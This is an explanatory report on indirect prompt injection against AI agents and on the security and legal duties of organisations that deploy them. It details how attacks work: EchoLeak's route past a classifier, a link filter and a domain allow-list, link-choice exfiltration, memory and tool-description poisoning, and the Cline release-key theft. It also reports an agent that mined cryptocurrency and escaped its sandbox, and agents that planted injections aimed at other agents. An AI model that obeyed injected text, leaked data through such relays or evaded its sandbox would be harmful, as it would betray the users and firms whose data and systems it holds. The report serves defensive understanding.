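# Security obligations for generative AI systems that read external data

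## Which systems and which obligations are at issue?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or audio from instructions in ordinary language. Organisations increasingly connect it to their email, their files and the web, so much of the text it works from comes from outsiders, who can hide instructions there that the system may carry out. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that current defences do not fully protect against it. An organisation that runs such a system therefore has to decide how much risk to accept, under laws that mostly predate the attack. UK data protection law, for instance, requires "appropriate" security, and the organisation must work out what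 that means for a system that may follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### One request, from question to tool call

Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that has most of the relevant parts. It is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from all the text before it. In a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before all other input, the developer tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. A user asks for the net income of a company, ACME, in the first quarter of 2020.

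The model's training may not have covered that figure. Ordinary software therefore searches a store of documents, selects those relevant to the question, such as ACME's announcement of its results, and places them alongside the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets an operator update the information the system draws on without retraining the model. The context window is all the text available to the model at one moment, which here includes the system prompt, the question and the retrieved documents. The model uses that text to predict an answer of $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. When the user then asks about operating cash flow, the software sends the earlier exchange along with the new question.

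Suppose the user now wants the figures emailed to a colleague. An LLM can only produce text, so it needs a tool to send the email. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a search, a database query or sending an email. To call a tool, the model writes its name and inputs, here the address, subject and message, in a format the developer has fixed. Ordinary software reads this output, runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues generating text.

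An agent is a system in which an LLM chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to reach a goal. The software around the model has the access to mailboxes and databases, and an organisation can restrict that access there. Each call may bring more untrusted content into the context window, meaning any material that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered.

An agent can start to act without anyone asking it a question. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes "triggers", the conditions on which an agent starts to act. The arrival of a message can be a trigger.

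### The email assistant and the attack on it

A firm might put an agent on its customer-service mailbox. Each incoming email triggers the agent, and the software places the email and its attachments in the context window after the firm's system prompt, so anyone who knows the firm's address can put text there. The agent has three tools: it can read the mailbox, look up customer records and send messages. When a customer asks when her contract renews, the agent looks up her record and replies with the date, and no employee sees the exchange. This design is ordinary. *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, gives almost the same example: an agent that reads an email, extracts data, queries internal databases and responds without human intervention.

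Direct prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system's user enters instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a shopper might tell a retailer's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in content the system will later read, so that the system acts on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it for interview.

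Both attacks exploit the fact that an LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. They differ in who is harmed. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user, who did nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. They describe two attacks on models built into email programs. In one, the injected text causes the model to forward messages to the attacker's inbox. In the other, it causes the model to send similar malicious emails to all the user's contacts, spreading the attack like a worm. The instructions can also be inside images attached to emails, as officials warn in the UK government's *AI Insights*.

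In both cases, the assistant already has legitimate access to the mailbox and the records, and the attacker gets it to misuse that access rather than breaking in. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

### Five conventional security terms

Much of the advice on securing agents consists of established practice from before LLMs, and five terms recur in it.

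Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of permissions that are too broad. For the assistant above, least privilege might mean access only to the record of the customer who wrote in.

Authentication verifies the identity of a user, device or program, for instance by a password or secret key. Authorisation determines what that user, device or program may do. An agent usually authenticates to a database with its own key or token, and a thief who copies it can pose as the agent. An indirect prompt injection does not require stealing the key or token, because the agent itself uses it to make the attacker's request.

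Segmentation divides a network or system into zones and controls access between them, so that an intruder in one zone does not automatically reach the others. Security staff call an intruder's movement from zone to zone "lateral movement." If the firm's assistant runs in the same zone as its billing system, an intruder who compromises the assistant may be able to reach the billing system too.

Logging means recording what users and systems did. For LLM systems, David C suggests that the records may need to include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that attackers probably have to refine an injection before it works, so monitoring failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

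Incident response is an organisation's prepared process for containing an attack, investigating it and restoring normal service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an organisation should have a tested response plan before it introduces agents. For the email assistant, the plan would have to specify who can switch off its sending tool at night and how the firm would find out which records the assistant had already sent.

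### Where an obligation can come from

The documents that recommend these measures differ greatly in legal force, and their titles do not reliably show how binding they are. Most of the examples below are British because UK regulators have explained these differences unusually clearly.

Statute, which is law made by a legislature, ranks highest. EU regulations such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rank equally because they bind organisations directly. An organisation that ignores a statutory duty breaks the law. Under the UK GDPR, the regulator can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the people affected may sue.

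The next category is binding regulatory rules, which a regulator makes under a statutory power and which are effectively law for the firms it supervises. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) marks every provision in its Handbook with a letter showing the provision's status, and the FCA's *Reader's Guide* (2024) explains the letters. A firm that contravenes a provision marked R (rule) may face enforcement action and a claim for damages. Provisions marked E (evidential) are not binding in their own right. Each relates to a binding rule, and may state that failing to comply with the provision tends to establish a breach of that rule.

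Regulators' guidance explains how a regulator reads the law or suggests ways to comply with it. Ignoring it is not a breach. But if a firm follows the FCA's guidance, marked G, in the circumstances the guidance covers, the FCA treats the firm as having complied with the underlying rule. A firm that takes another approach does not have that protection and has to justify its approach on its merits.

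FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), on generative AI, states that it creates no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A firm could ignore the notice without penalty and still be in breach of the rules it refers to.

A statutory code of practice is a code that an Act of Parliament directs a regulator to prepare. It carries more legal weight than ordinary guidance but less than a rule. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), failure to follow a code under that Act does not in itself make anyone liable. But the code is admissible as evidence, and the courts and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, must take it into account if it was in force at the time and appears relevant.

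Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the UK's Information Commissioner to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The firm expects the code to take effect no earlier than 2027 and to carry the same weight as the existing statutory codes. For now, the AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is still ordinary guidance.

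A voluntary code can be worded almost identically to a binding rule. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has numbered provisions that use the word "shall", including one that limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. But the government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so an organisation that has not adopted the code has no obligations under it. Advice from security agencies is also voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners disclaim any intention to give legal advice, and NIST states that its guidance creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. Following NIST's guidance in full therefore does not give an organisation the protection that the FCA attaches to its own guidance.

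Technical standards are detailed specifications from standards bodies, often precise enough for an auditor to check compliance. ISO 27001, on managing information security, is the best known of those relevant here. The UK government wrote its voluntary code partly for use in developing an AI security standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Such a standard is binding only when a statute, rule or contract requires compliance with it. In the financial sector, "technical standards" also means binding legislation that the FCA either inherited from EU law or made itself.

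### How guidance becomes part of "appropriate" security

Voluntary documents matter largely because statutes on security are usually general. The UK GDPR requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", judged against the state of the art, the cost and the risk to individuals, and somebody has to decide what those words require in practice. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against Capita, a British outsourcing company, records in detail how a regulator did so.

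The Capita case did not involve AI. In March 2023 attackers gained access to a device on Capita's network, and about four and a half hours later they were using a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful kinds of account on a Windows network. They took data about 6,656,037 people. The Commissioner accepted that he had to use his own judgement to decide what was "appropriate", and he drew on guidance from the NCSC, ISO 27001, NIST's cybersecurity framework and two other industry frameworks, none of them binding. He fined two Capita companies £14 million in total for infringing the UK GDPR, even though Capita was accredited under ISO 27001. Since 2018 the NCSC had recommended splitting administrator accounts into tiers to apply the principle of least privilege, and the Commissioner's finding that Capita was not following this advice was important evidence of the infringement.

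An organisation might fairly object that it cannot know in advance which of many voluntary documents a regulator will rely on after a breach. Capita complained that the legal regime lacked certainty, while admitting that its security had fallen short. HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches* makes the related point that findings a regulator reaches with hindsight are hard to challenge. The objection is weak on Capita's facts, because the NCSC's advice had been public for five years and other bodies recommended much the same. It would be stronger against a regulator who relied on a very recent document about AI agents. No court has tested the Commissioner's reasoning in this case, because Capita settled and agreed not to appeal.

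The ICO has removed some of the uncertainty about least privilege. In its statement *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), it told other organisations to follow the NCSC's guidance on lateral movement and to apply least privilege throughout. A firm breaks no rule merely by departing from that advice, for example by letting an email assistant read every customer's record when it needs only one at a time. After a leak, though, the firm would have to persuade the ICO that such wide access had been appropriate.

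## Why can text in a retrieved document take control of the system?

The system prompt, the user's question and a retrieved email all reach an LLM as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers mark the start of each part with a tag naming its role, such as system, user or tool result, but the tags are also tokens. Training makes the model tend to follow text under the system tag over text under the others, but nothing in the model checks whether an instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

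That tendency can be weak. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, summarises a study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of how models tell these roles apart. The models relied more on a passage's style than on its tag. A user's message written in the style of a model's private reasoning could pass for that reasoning and lead the model to do something it would normally refuse. When the researchers reworded such passages to remove that style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have found the two versions equivalent.

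The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, using text hidden on a web page to make a chatbot override its system rules. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recount this work and report that most people regarded such attacks as theoretical until 2025, when researchers showed that a single email could extract confidential data from a widely used Microsoft product.

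### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes visitors' input directly into its SQL queries, so a visitor who types SQL commands where the site expects a name can read or change the entire database.

Programmers fix this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with empty slots, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database engine treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as a command. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. It peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

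In his December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C argues that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently. An LLM only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour the system prompt, label untrusted text or try to detect attacks, but he regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

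David C prefers to treat the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf it is acting before it uses its privileges. He argues that an LLM cannot be repaired in this way, so an organisation can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

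### Can anyone solve the problem?

David C argues that injection "may never" be fully mitigated, which is weaker than a proof of impossibility. His premise is about how current models work. Computer memory once had a comparable weakness, because it holds program code and data as the same kind of bits, and attackers learned to make processors run data as code. Chip designers responded by adding hardware protections, and David C cites one in ARM processors that enforces the separation between code and data. Somebody may yet design a model that tracks where each token came from and cannot treat an outsider's text as a command. Ye and colleagues leave the same possibility open. They expect defenders to keep patching one attack after another unless models learn to perceive roles reliably.

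Even with perfect labels, the email assistant would have to act on what its emails mean, whereas a database can store a customer's name without acting on its meaning. A customer who asks for her renewal date is an outsider making a request that the assistant is supposed to answer. The assistant must therefore carry out some requests from untrusted content and refuse others, depending on what they mean and what rights the sender has. A rule that outside text may never influence the assistant's actions would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering email. Human staff face the same problem with fraudulent emails and sometimes get it wrong.

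The NCSC's argument supports the conclusion that current models do not solve the problem, and it gives good reason to doubt that changing the model alone will. It does not show that the problem is unsolvable, and it does not apply to ordinary software outside the model, which can block a tool call whatever the model writes.

Recent test results do little to change this. Willison reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in its coding agent. That is a large improvement, but the test measured how the models responded to particular attacks, whereas a parameterised query protects equally well against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect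 prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### An attack on the email assistant

The customer-service assistant from the previous section can read a mailbox, look up customer records and send messages. An attack on it might run as follows.

The attacker emails the firm's public address. Most of the message looks like an ordinary enquiry, but one passage, worded like a routine business procedure, is an instruction to send other customers' details to an outside address. The email's arrival triggers the agent, and the text enters the context window before any employee opens it.

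The model now predicts what comes next. The system prompt instructs it to deal with the sender's request, and the email contains a request, so a call to the customer database is a plausible continuation, and the model writes one. The surrounding software checks that the call is correctly formatted, and the database checks that the agent's key allows it to read the records. Both checks succeed, and the records enter the context window. The model then writes a call to the sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the records in the message body, and the mail server sends the message.

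Every conventional component in this sequence worked as designed. The database accepted a valid key, and the mail server sent a message from a valid account. The log contains two kinds of tool call that the assistant makes routinely. An investigator would notice something wrong only by comparing the records the assistant looked up with the identity of the customer who wrote in.

The attack may well fail, because the model may ignore the passage or flag it. But each attempt takes only one email, so the attacker can reword the passage and try again.

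### What the attacker needs

The data left the firm because the assistant had access to private data, was exposed to untrusted content, and had a way to send data out. Without access to customer records, an attacker would have had nothing to steal. If only employees could have put text in the context window, an outsider could not have given the assistant instructions. Without an outbound channel, the records would have stayed in the context window. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination and warned that an attacker can easily trick any agent that has all three.

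Organisations can easily overlook a route by which data can leave the system, because it need not be a messaging tool. Any request to an outside web server can carry data in its URL. If a model includes an image link in its answer and the user's browser loads the image automatically, the server hosting the image receives whatever the model put in the URL.

An attacker can extract private data through even a narrow channel. Anthropic had designed the web-reading tool in its Claude chatbot so that the model could not visit an address it had composed itself, which should have stopped it from putting private data into an address. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in July 2026 with a website whose pages offered a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Paul used the site to get Claude to spell out private details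 by choosing links, and his server recorded the choices, giving him the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

An attacker who wants to cause harm rather than steal data does not need to get any information out of the system. Deleting records, paying a false invoice or approving a refund requires only that the system read untrusted content and have a tool powerful enough to take the action. Even strict controls on outgoing data would therefore not prevent a fraudulent refund. For systems that combine untrusted content with powerful tools, David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

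An incident at Meta in 2026 shows how much the choice of tools matters, although it involved no hidden text. Meta had let its support chatbot take users through account recovery. Hackers asked it to link high-profile Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. Willison doubts that this counts as prompt injection. But if the chatbot had also read outsiders' documents, an attacker could have tried to use the same tool by hiding instructions in one of them.

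A system without tools can't send or delete anything, but it can still mislead the people who rely on it. If a recruiter's LLM reads a doctored CV, the wrong candidate may get the interview.

### How the text gets in

An attacker can inject instructions through any channel that feeds the context window, including some that are hard for a person to inspect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70% of the injected instructions collected from web pages were in places browsers do not display, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page. An agent that read the raw page would take in instructions that a person checking it in a browser would not see.

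Anyone who knows a person's address can send them an email or calendar invitation. Shared files usually come from colleagues, but that is weak evidence that their text is trustworthy. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that instructions hidden in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant alter a new document a user was drafting from it, and copy the instructions into the draft. Anyone who later used that draft as source material could spread the instructions further. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published, but Willison reports that no mitigation yet covers the full class of attack.

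Tools bring text into the context window through their results and their descriptions. The results may include text written by outsiders, such as a search result, a database field or the title of a bug report. The software adds each tool's description to indicate when the model should call it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how an outside tool supplier can hide instructions in these descriptions to make the agent leak data. The firm may have approved the tool without anyone checking its description for an attack.

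Some agents save notes from one session to use in later ones. Such an agent may save a false note from a malicious document and act on the note weeks later in an unrelated task, when the document is no longer in the context window. Chu cites an experiment, MINJA, in which attackers planted false memories through ordinary queries alone, and 98.2% of the injections succeeded. When agents work in teams, a compromised agent can also pass instructions to others that trust its messages.

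### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have documented the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in unusual detail. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but it reads their mailboxes, and anyone can send them email. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an attacker could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack, which had to get past several separate defences.

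Microsoft first ran incoming text through a classifier, a model trained to recognise injection attempts. The researchers wrote their email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. A retrieval system commonly divides long documents into chunks and fetches those closest in meaning to the user's question. The researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as guidance on a common workplace topic such as leave or onboarding. They repeated the instructions in each section. An employee who asked Copilot about any of these topics might bring the email into the context window, alongside internal documents.

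The instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image on the attacker's server. Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, and Copilot removed external links from its answers. But the filter recognised only the usual link notation, and the researchers used a less common one that produced the same result. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image.

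The remaining defence was that Microsoft's page allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains, which did not include the attacker's server. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch any outside address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, and the employee might have seen no more than a broken image.

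Security specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click a link. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email, but employees ask such questions in their ordinary work. The attacker could then obtain anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and any files retrieved for the question.

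EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On the same ten-point severity scale, Microsoft rated it 9.3, or critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high (GCVE, 2025). Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely, without an account or any action by the victim, and seriously compromise confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the effects extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

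Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak against a live product and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published the vulnerability on 11 June. Ravia, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack before the fix. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no known exploitation.

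The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe include stripping the uncommon links and embedded images from external content before Copilot reads it. This closes the route the researchers used, but it does not give the model a way to tell an outsider's instructions from a user's, and researchers have since found similar routes in other products. Willison describes two cases from January 2026. In the first, researchers showed that the email program Superhuman could leak dozens of sensitive emails when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain, and Google Forms on that domain would store any data sent in an image request. In the second, researchers got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which restricted outgoing traffic to approved domains, by having the agent upload them to Anthropic's own service under the attacker's account. In all three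 products, the developers had approved a domain because they trusted its owner, and the attacker used a service on that domain as a relay.

### What attackers did in 2026

Reports of injection "in the wild" mix several kinds of event. A researcher may have shown that an attack works, someone may have placed hostile text where an agent could read it, or an organisation may have lost something. There is far more evidence of demonstrations than of losses.

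Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser extension to an agent's stored memory. Victims might never find out about some of these attacks. In one called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's research agent to search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might not appear in any log on the user's computer or company network (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The researchers reported that ShadowLeak succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

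Injection attempts are common too, but most are crude or are not aimed at theft. The largest academic count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of an October 2025 archive of the public web. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly eight pages per million. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were meant to extract data, mostly by asking for the system prompt. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Website owners used thousands more defensively, to stop AI systems from reusing their content or to expose bots posing as people. In the team's tests, models complied with at most 8% of the injections.

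Those figures probably undercount the more skilled attacks. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and then checked the matches. The EchoLeak email was written to avoid such phrases. The researchers also searched only public web pages, so they would have missed instructions sent by email or stored in shared files, where an attacker targeting a particular firm would be more likely to put them.

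Google ran a similar search and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI agents away, and the few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. It also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no totals with that percentage, so the increase may be from a small base.

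Security vendors have reported more serious attempts, but they sell protection against these attacks, which is a reason for caution about their figures. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve a scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed checker. Another vendor, Zscaler, found a fake software manual with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that when Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 different models, the agent made the payment with four of them. This happened in Zscaler's test environment, so it does not show that any real user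 lost money.

Criminals seem to expect the attacks to become worthwhile. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that Proofpoint, another vendor, saw prompt injection tools for sale by subscription on closed criminal forums. The advertisements show that sellers hope to find buyers, but they provide little evidence of whether the tools work.

Some injection attempts now come from AI agents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking exercises with live internet access. One agent mistook a real software project for part of its exercise and hid an injection aimed at other coding agents in a bug report. According to Willison, the institute said that the agents' attempts against real targets failed and that it knew of no resulting harm.

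The best-documented real compromise linked to injection involved Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Cline used Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and its title went straight into the prompt of an agent that could run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that a crafted title could make the agent run an attacker's code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

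The bug-sorting agent did not have the keys for publishing new versions of Cline's software, which should have limited the damage. But it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release process, which did have the keys. Khan showed that an attacker could use the agent to plant files in that store, wait for the release process to load them and then steal the keys.

On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the attacker's only change was to add a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer. The version was available for about eight hours. The security company Rescana estimates that it was downloaded around 4,000 times and found no evidence of data theft.

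Prompt injection probably caused the unauthorised release, but accounts differ on how certain this is. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's test code before he announced the flaw, and used it against the bug-sorting agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the key.

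Few losses have been confirmed, which is some evidence that attackers still have easier ways to make money. Google suggests the same, noting that injection used to be difficult and that hijacked systems often failed to do what the attacker wanted. It expects both obstacles to shrink. The small number of confirmed losses is weaker evidence that firms are safe, because some thefts may have gone unnoticed and therefore unreported. A victim of an attack like EchoLeak would have seen a broken image at most, and a victim of one like ShadowLeak might have had no record of it.

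## Which conventional security controls help, and where do they stop?

An organisation that connects an agent to its mailbox usually already has controls for its other software, such as account management, network zones and logs. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) advise extending those controls to agents. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026.

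The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI security should be part of established cybersecurity frameworks, not a separate discipline. An AI system is software that runs on hardware and communicates over networks, so it faces many of the same threats as other IT. The agencies add that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents, and that security tools for agents still have gaps.

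A test of four popular agents that people run on their own computers, including OpenClaw, gives the agencies' position some support. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treated the LLM as an untrusted user and the software around it as the operating system that decides what the user may do. Several of the agents' protections failed even against a modestly capable attacker. For example, all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, a mistake operating-system designers learned to avoid long ago. The researchers concluded that well-established techniques can mitigate many of the flaws, but that some things agents do are insecure by design.

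Appendix A of the guidance lists the controls an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. The design items include strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a sandboxed environment. The development items include checks on suppliers, threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might act) and a tested incident response plan. Owners should also use only components they fully understand, which is hard because the agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque. The appendix has no separate item on patching or on limiting outbound traffic, although both mattered in the EchoLeak attack.

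The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". CISA's announcement omits this and lists only the milder recommendation not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, the advice rules out the email assistant, because it reads customer records. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take, and they conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. These passages are most consistent if low-risk work is the starting point and anything more sensitive needs a specific justification.

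### What authentication and perimeter controls check

Perimeter controls, such as firewalls, keep outsiders away from internal systems. They do little against the attack on the email assistant, because the firm publishes its address so that strangers can write to it. Once the email is in the context window, every further request comes from the assistant, which is inside the perimeter and has a valid key. The database can verify that a request came from the assistant, but not whether a stranger's email caused it.

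Stronger authentication does not change this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The hijacked assistant would pass this check because the attacker changed only the text it was reading.

The agencies use a hypothetical case to show the consequences for audit logs. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the logs "appear legitimate" and the organisation is slow to notice. Every log entry can be accurate, since the agent's account did take the recorded actions and had permission to take them.

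### Identities, privileges and authorisation

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should list these in a register and regularly compare it with the agents it is running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the register. Credentials should be short-lived, and the most powerful ones should be issued only when an action needs them.

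These measures work well against theft. A key that expired after each release would have given the thief in the Cline incident far less time to use it. Separate identities also let the firm disable the email assistant without stopping its other agents. However, the measures do not stop the injection, because it takes effect while the assistant holds a valid credential of its own.

Least privilege helps more because it limits what a hijacked agent can do. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. With write access only to the folders that patches change, it could not have deleted the logs.

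If the email assistant could look up only the record of the customer who wrote in, an attacker who asked for other customers' details would get nothing. The firm would need to verify the sender, because attackers can forge addresses. The restriction also works only for narrow jobs, since an assistant like Copilot, which answers employees' questions from all their emails and files, needs wide access to be useful. And least privilege cannot remove a permission the task requires, so an assistant that must issue refunds can still issue a fraudulent one.

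Per-request authorisation means checking permission each time an agent acts. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer-support agent obtains broad access when it starts and keeps using it without further checks. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use the agent to make account changes that should have required a new check. The agencies recommend a central service that approves or refuses each request as it arrives.

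How much this helps depends on what the service checks. If it checks only whether the assistant may read customer records, it will approve every such request during the attack. To help, it would have to check whether the assistant may read this particular record while handling this particular email. It would also have to get the sender's identity from the mail software, because an injection can change anything the model writes. A rule like that begins to control how data flows through the system, which is more a matter of system design than of conventional access control.

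### Segmentation, sandboxes and outbound traffic

Segmentation would keep an attacker who hijacked the email assistant from moving on to the firm's billing system. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and giving agents no write access to logs. Even a small connection can defeat the separation, as the shared store of temporary files did at Cline.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, classifies them by what they share with the host. A container uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker has another barrier to break through.

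Some vendors restrict their coding agents by default. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's Codex runs each task in a container without access to the host's files or network, and Claude Code starts in read-only mode and asks the user before it writes anything. Even so, *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox.

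A sandbox could limit the damage if the email assistant ran malicious code from an attachment. The attack in the previous section involves no such code. It uses the mailbox, the customer database and the sending tool, which the assistant needs to do its job, so the sandbox has to allow access to all three.

Sandboxes can also fail. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a 2025 case in which an experimental agent began mining cryptocurrency without instructions and used insecure connections to get out of its development sandbox. Its developers found out from unusual network traffic.

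Limits on outbound traffic address the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves. The agencies do not mention such limits in Appendix A, but elsewhere they list outbound network connections among the actions that may need human approval, and they recommend data loss prevention software, which checks for sensitive data on its way out.

A firewall rule would not stop the email assistant from sending the stolen records, because the mail server is an approved route. The firm could also let the assistant reply only to the sender, but in this attack the sender is the attacker, who would still receive the records. The restriction works only if the firm also limits the lookup tool to the sender's own record. Each customer's data could then go only to that customer.

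When outbound rules rely on a list of trusted destinations, attackers look for a trusted service that will pass data on, as in EchoLeak. Okemwa (2026) reported in June, in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, that researchers had found another such route in Copilot through Microsoft's own search engine. The route exposed company files and authentication codes.

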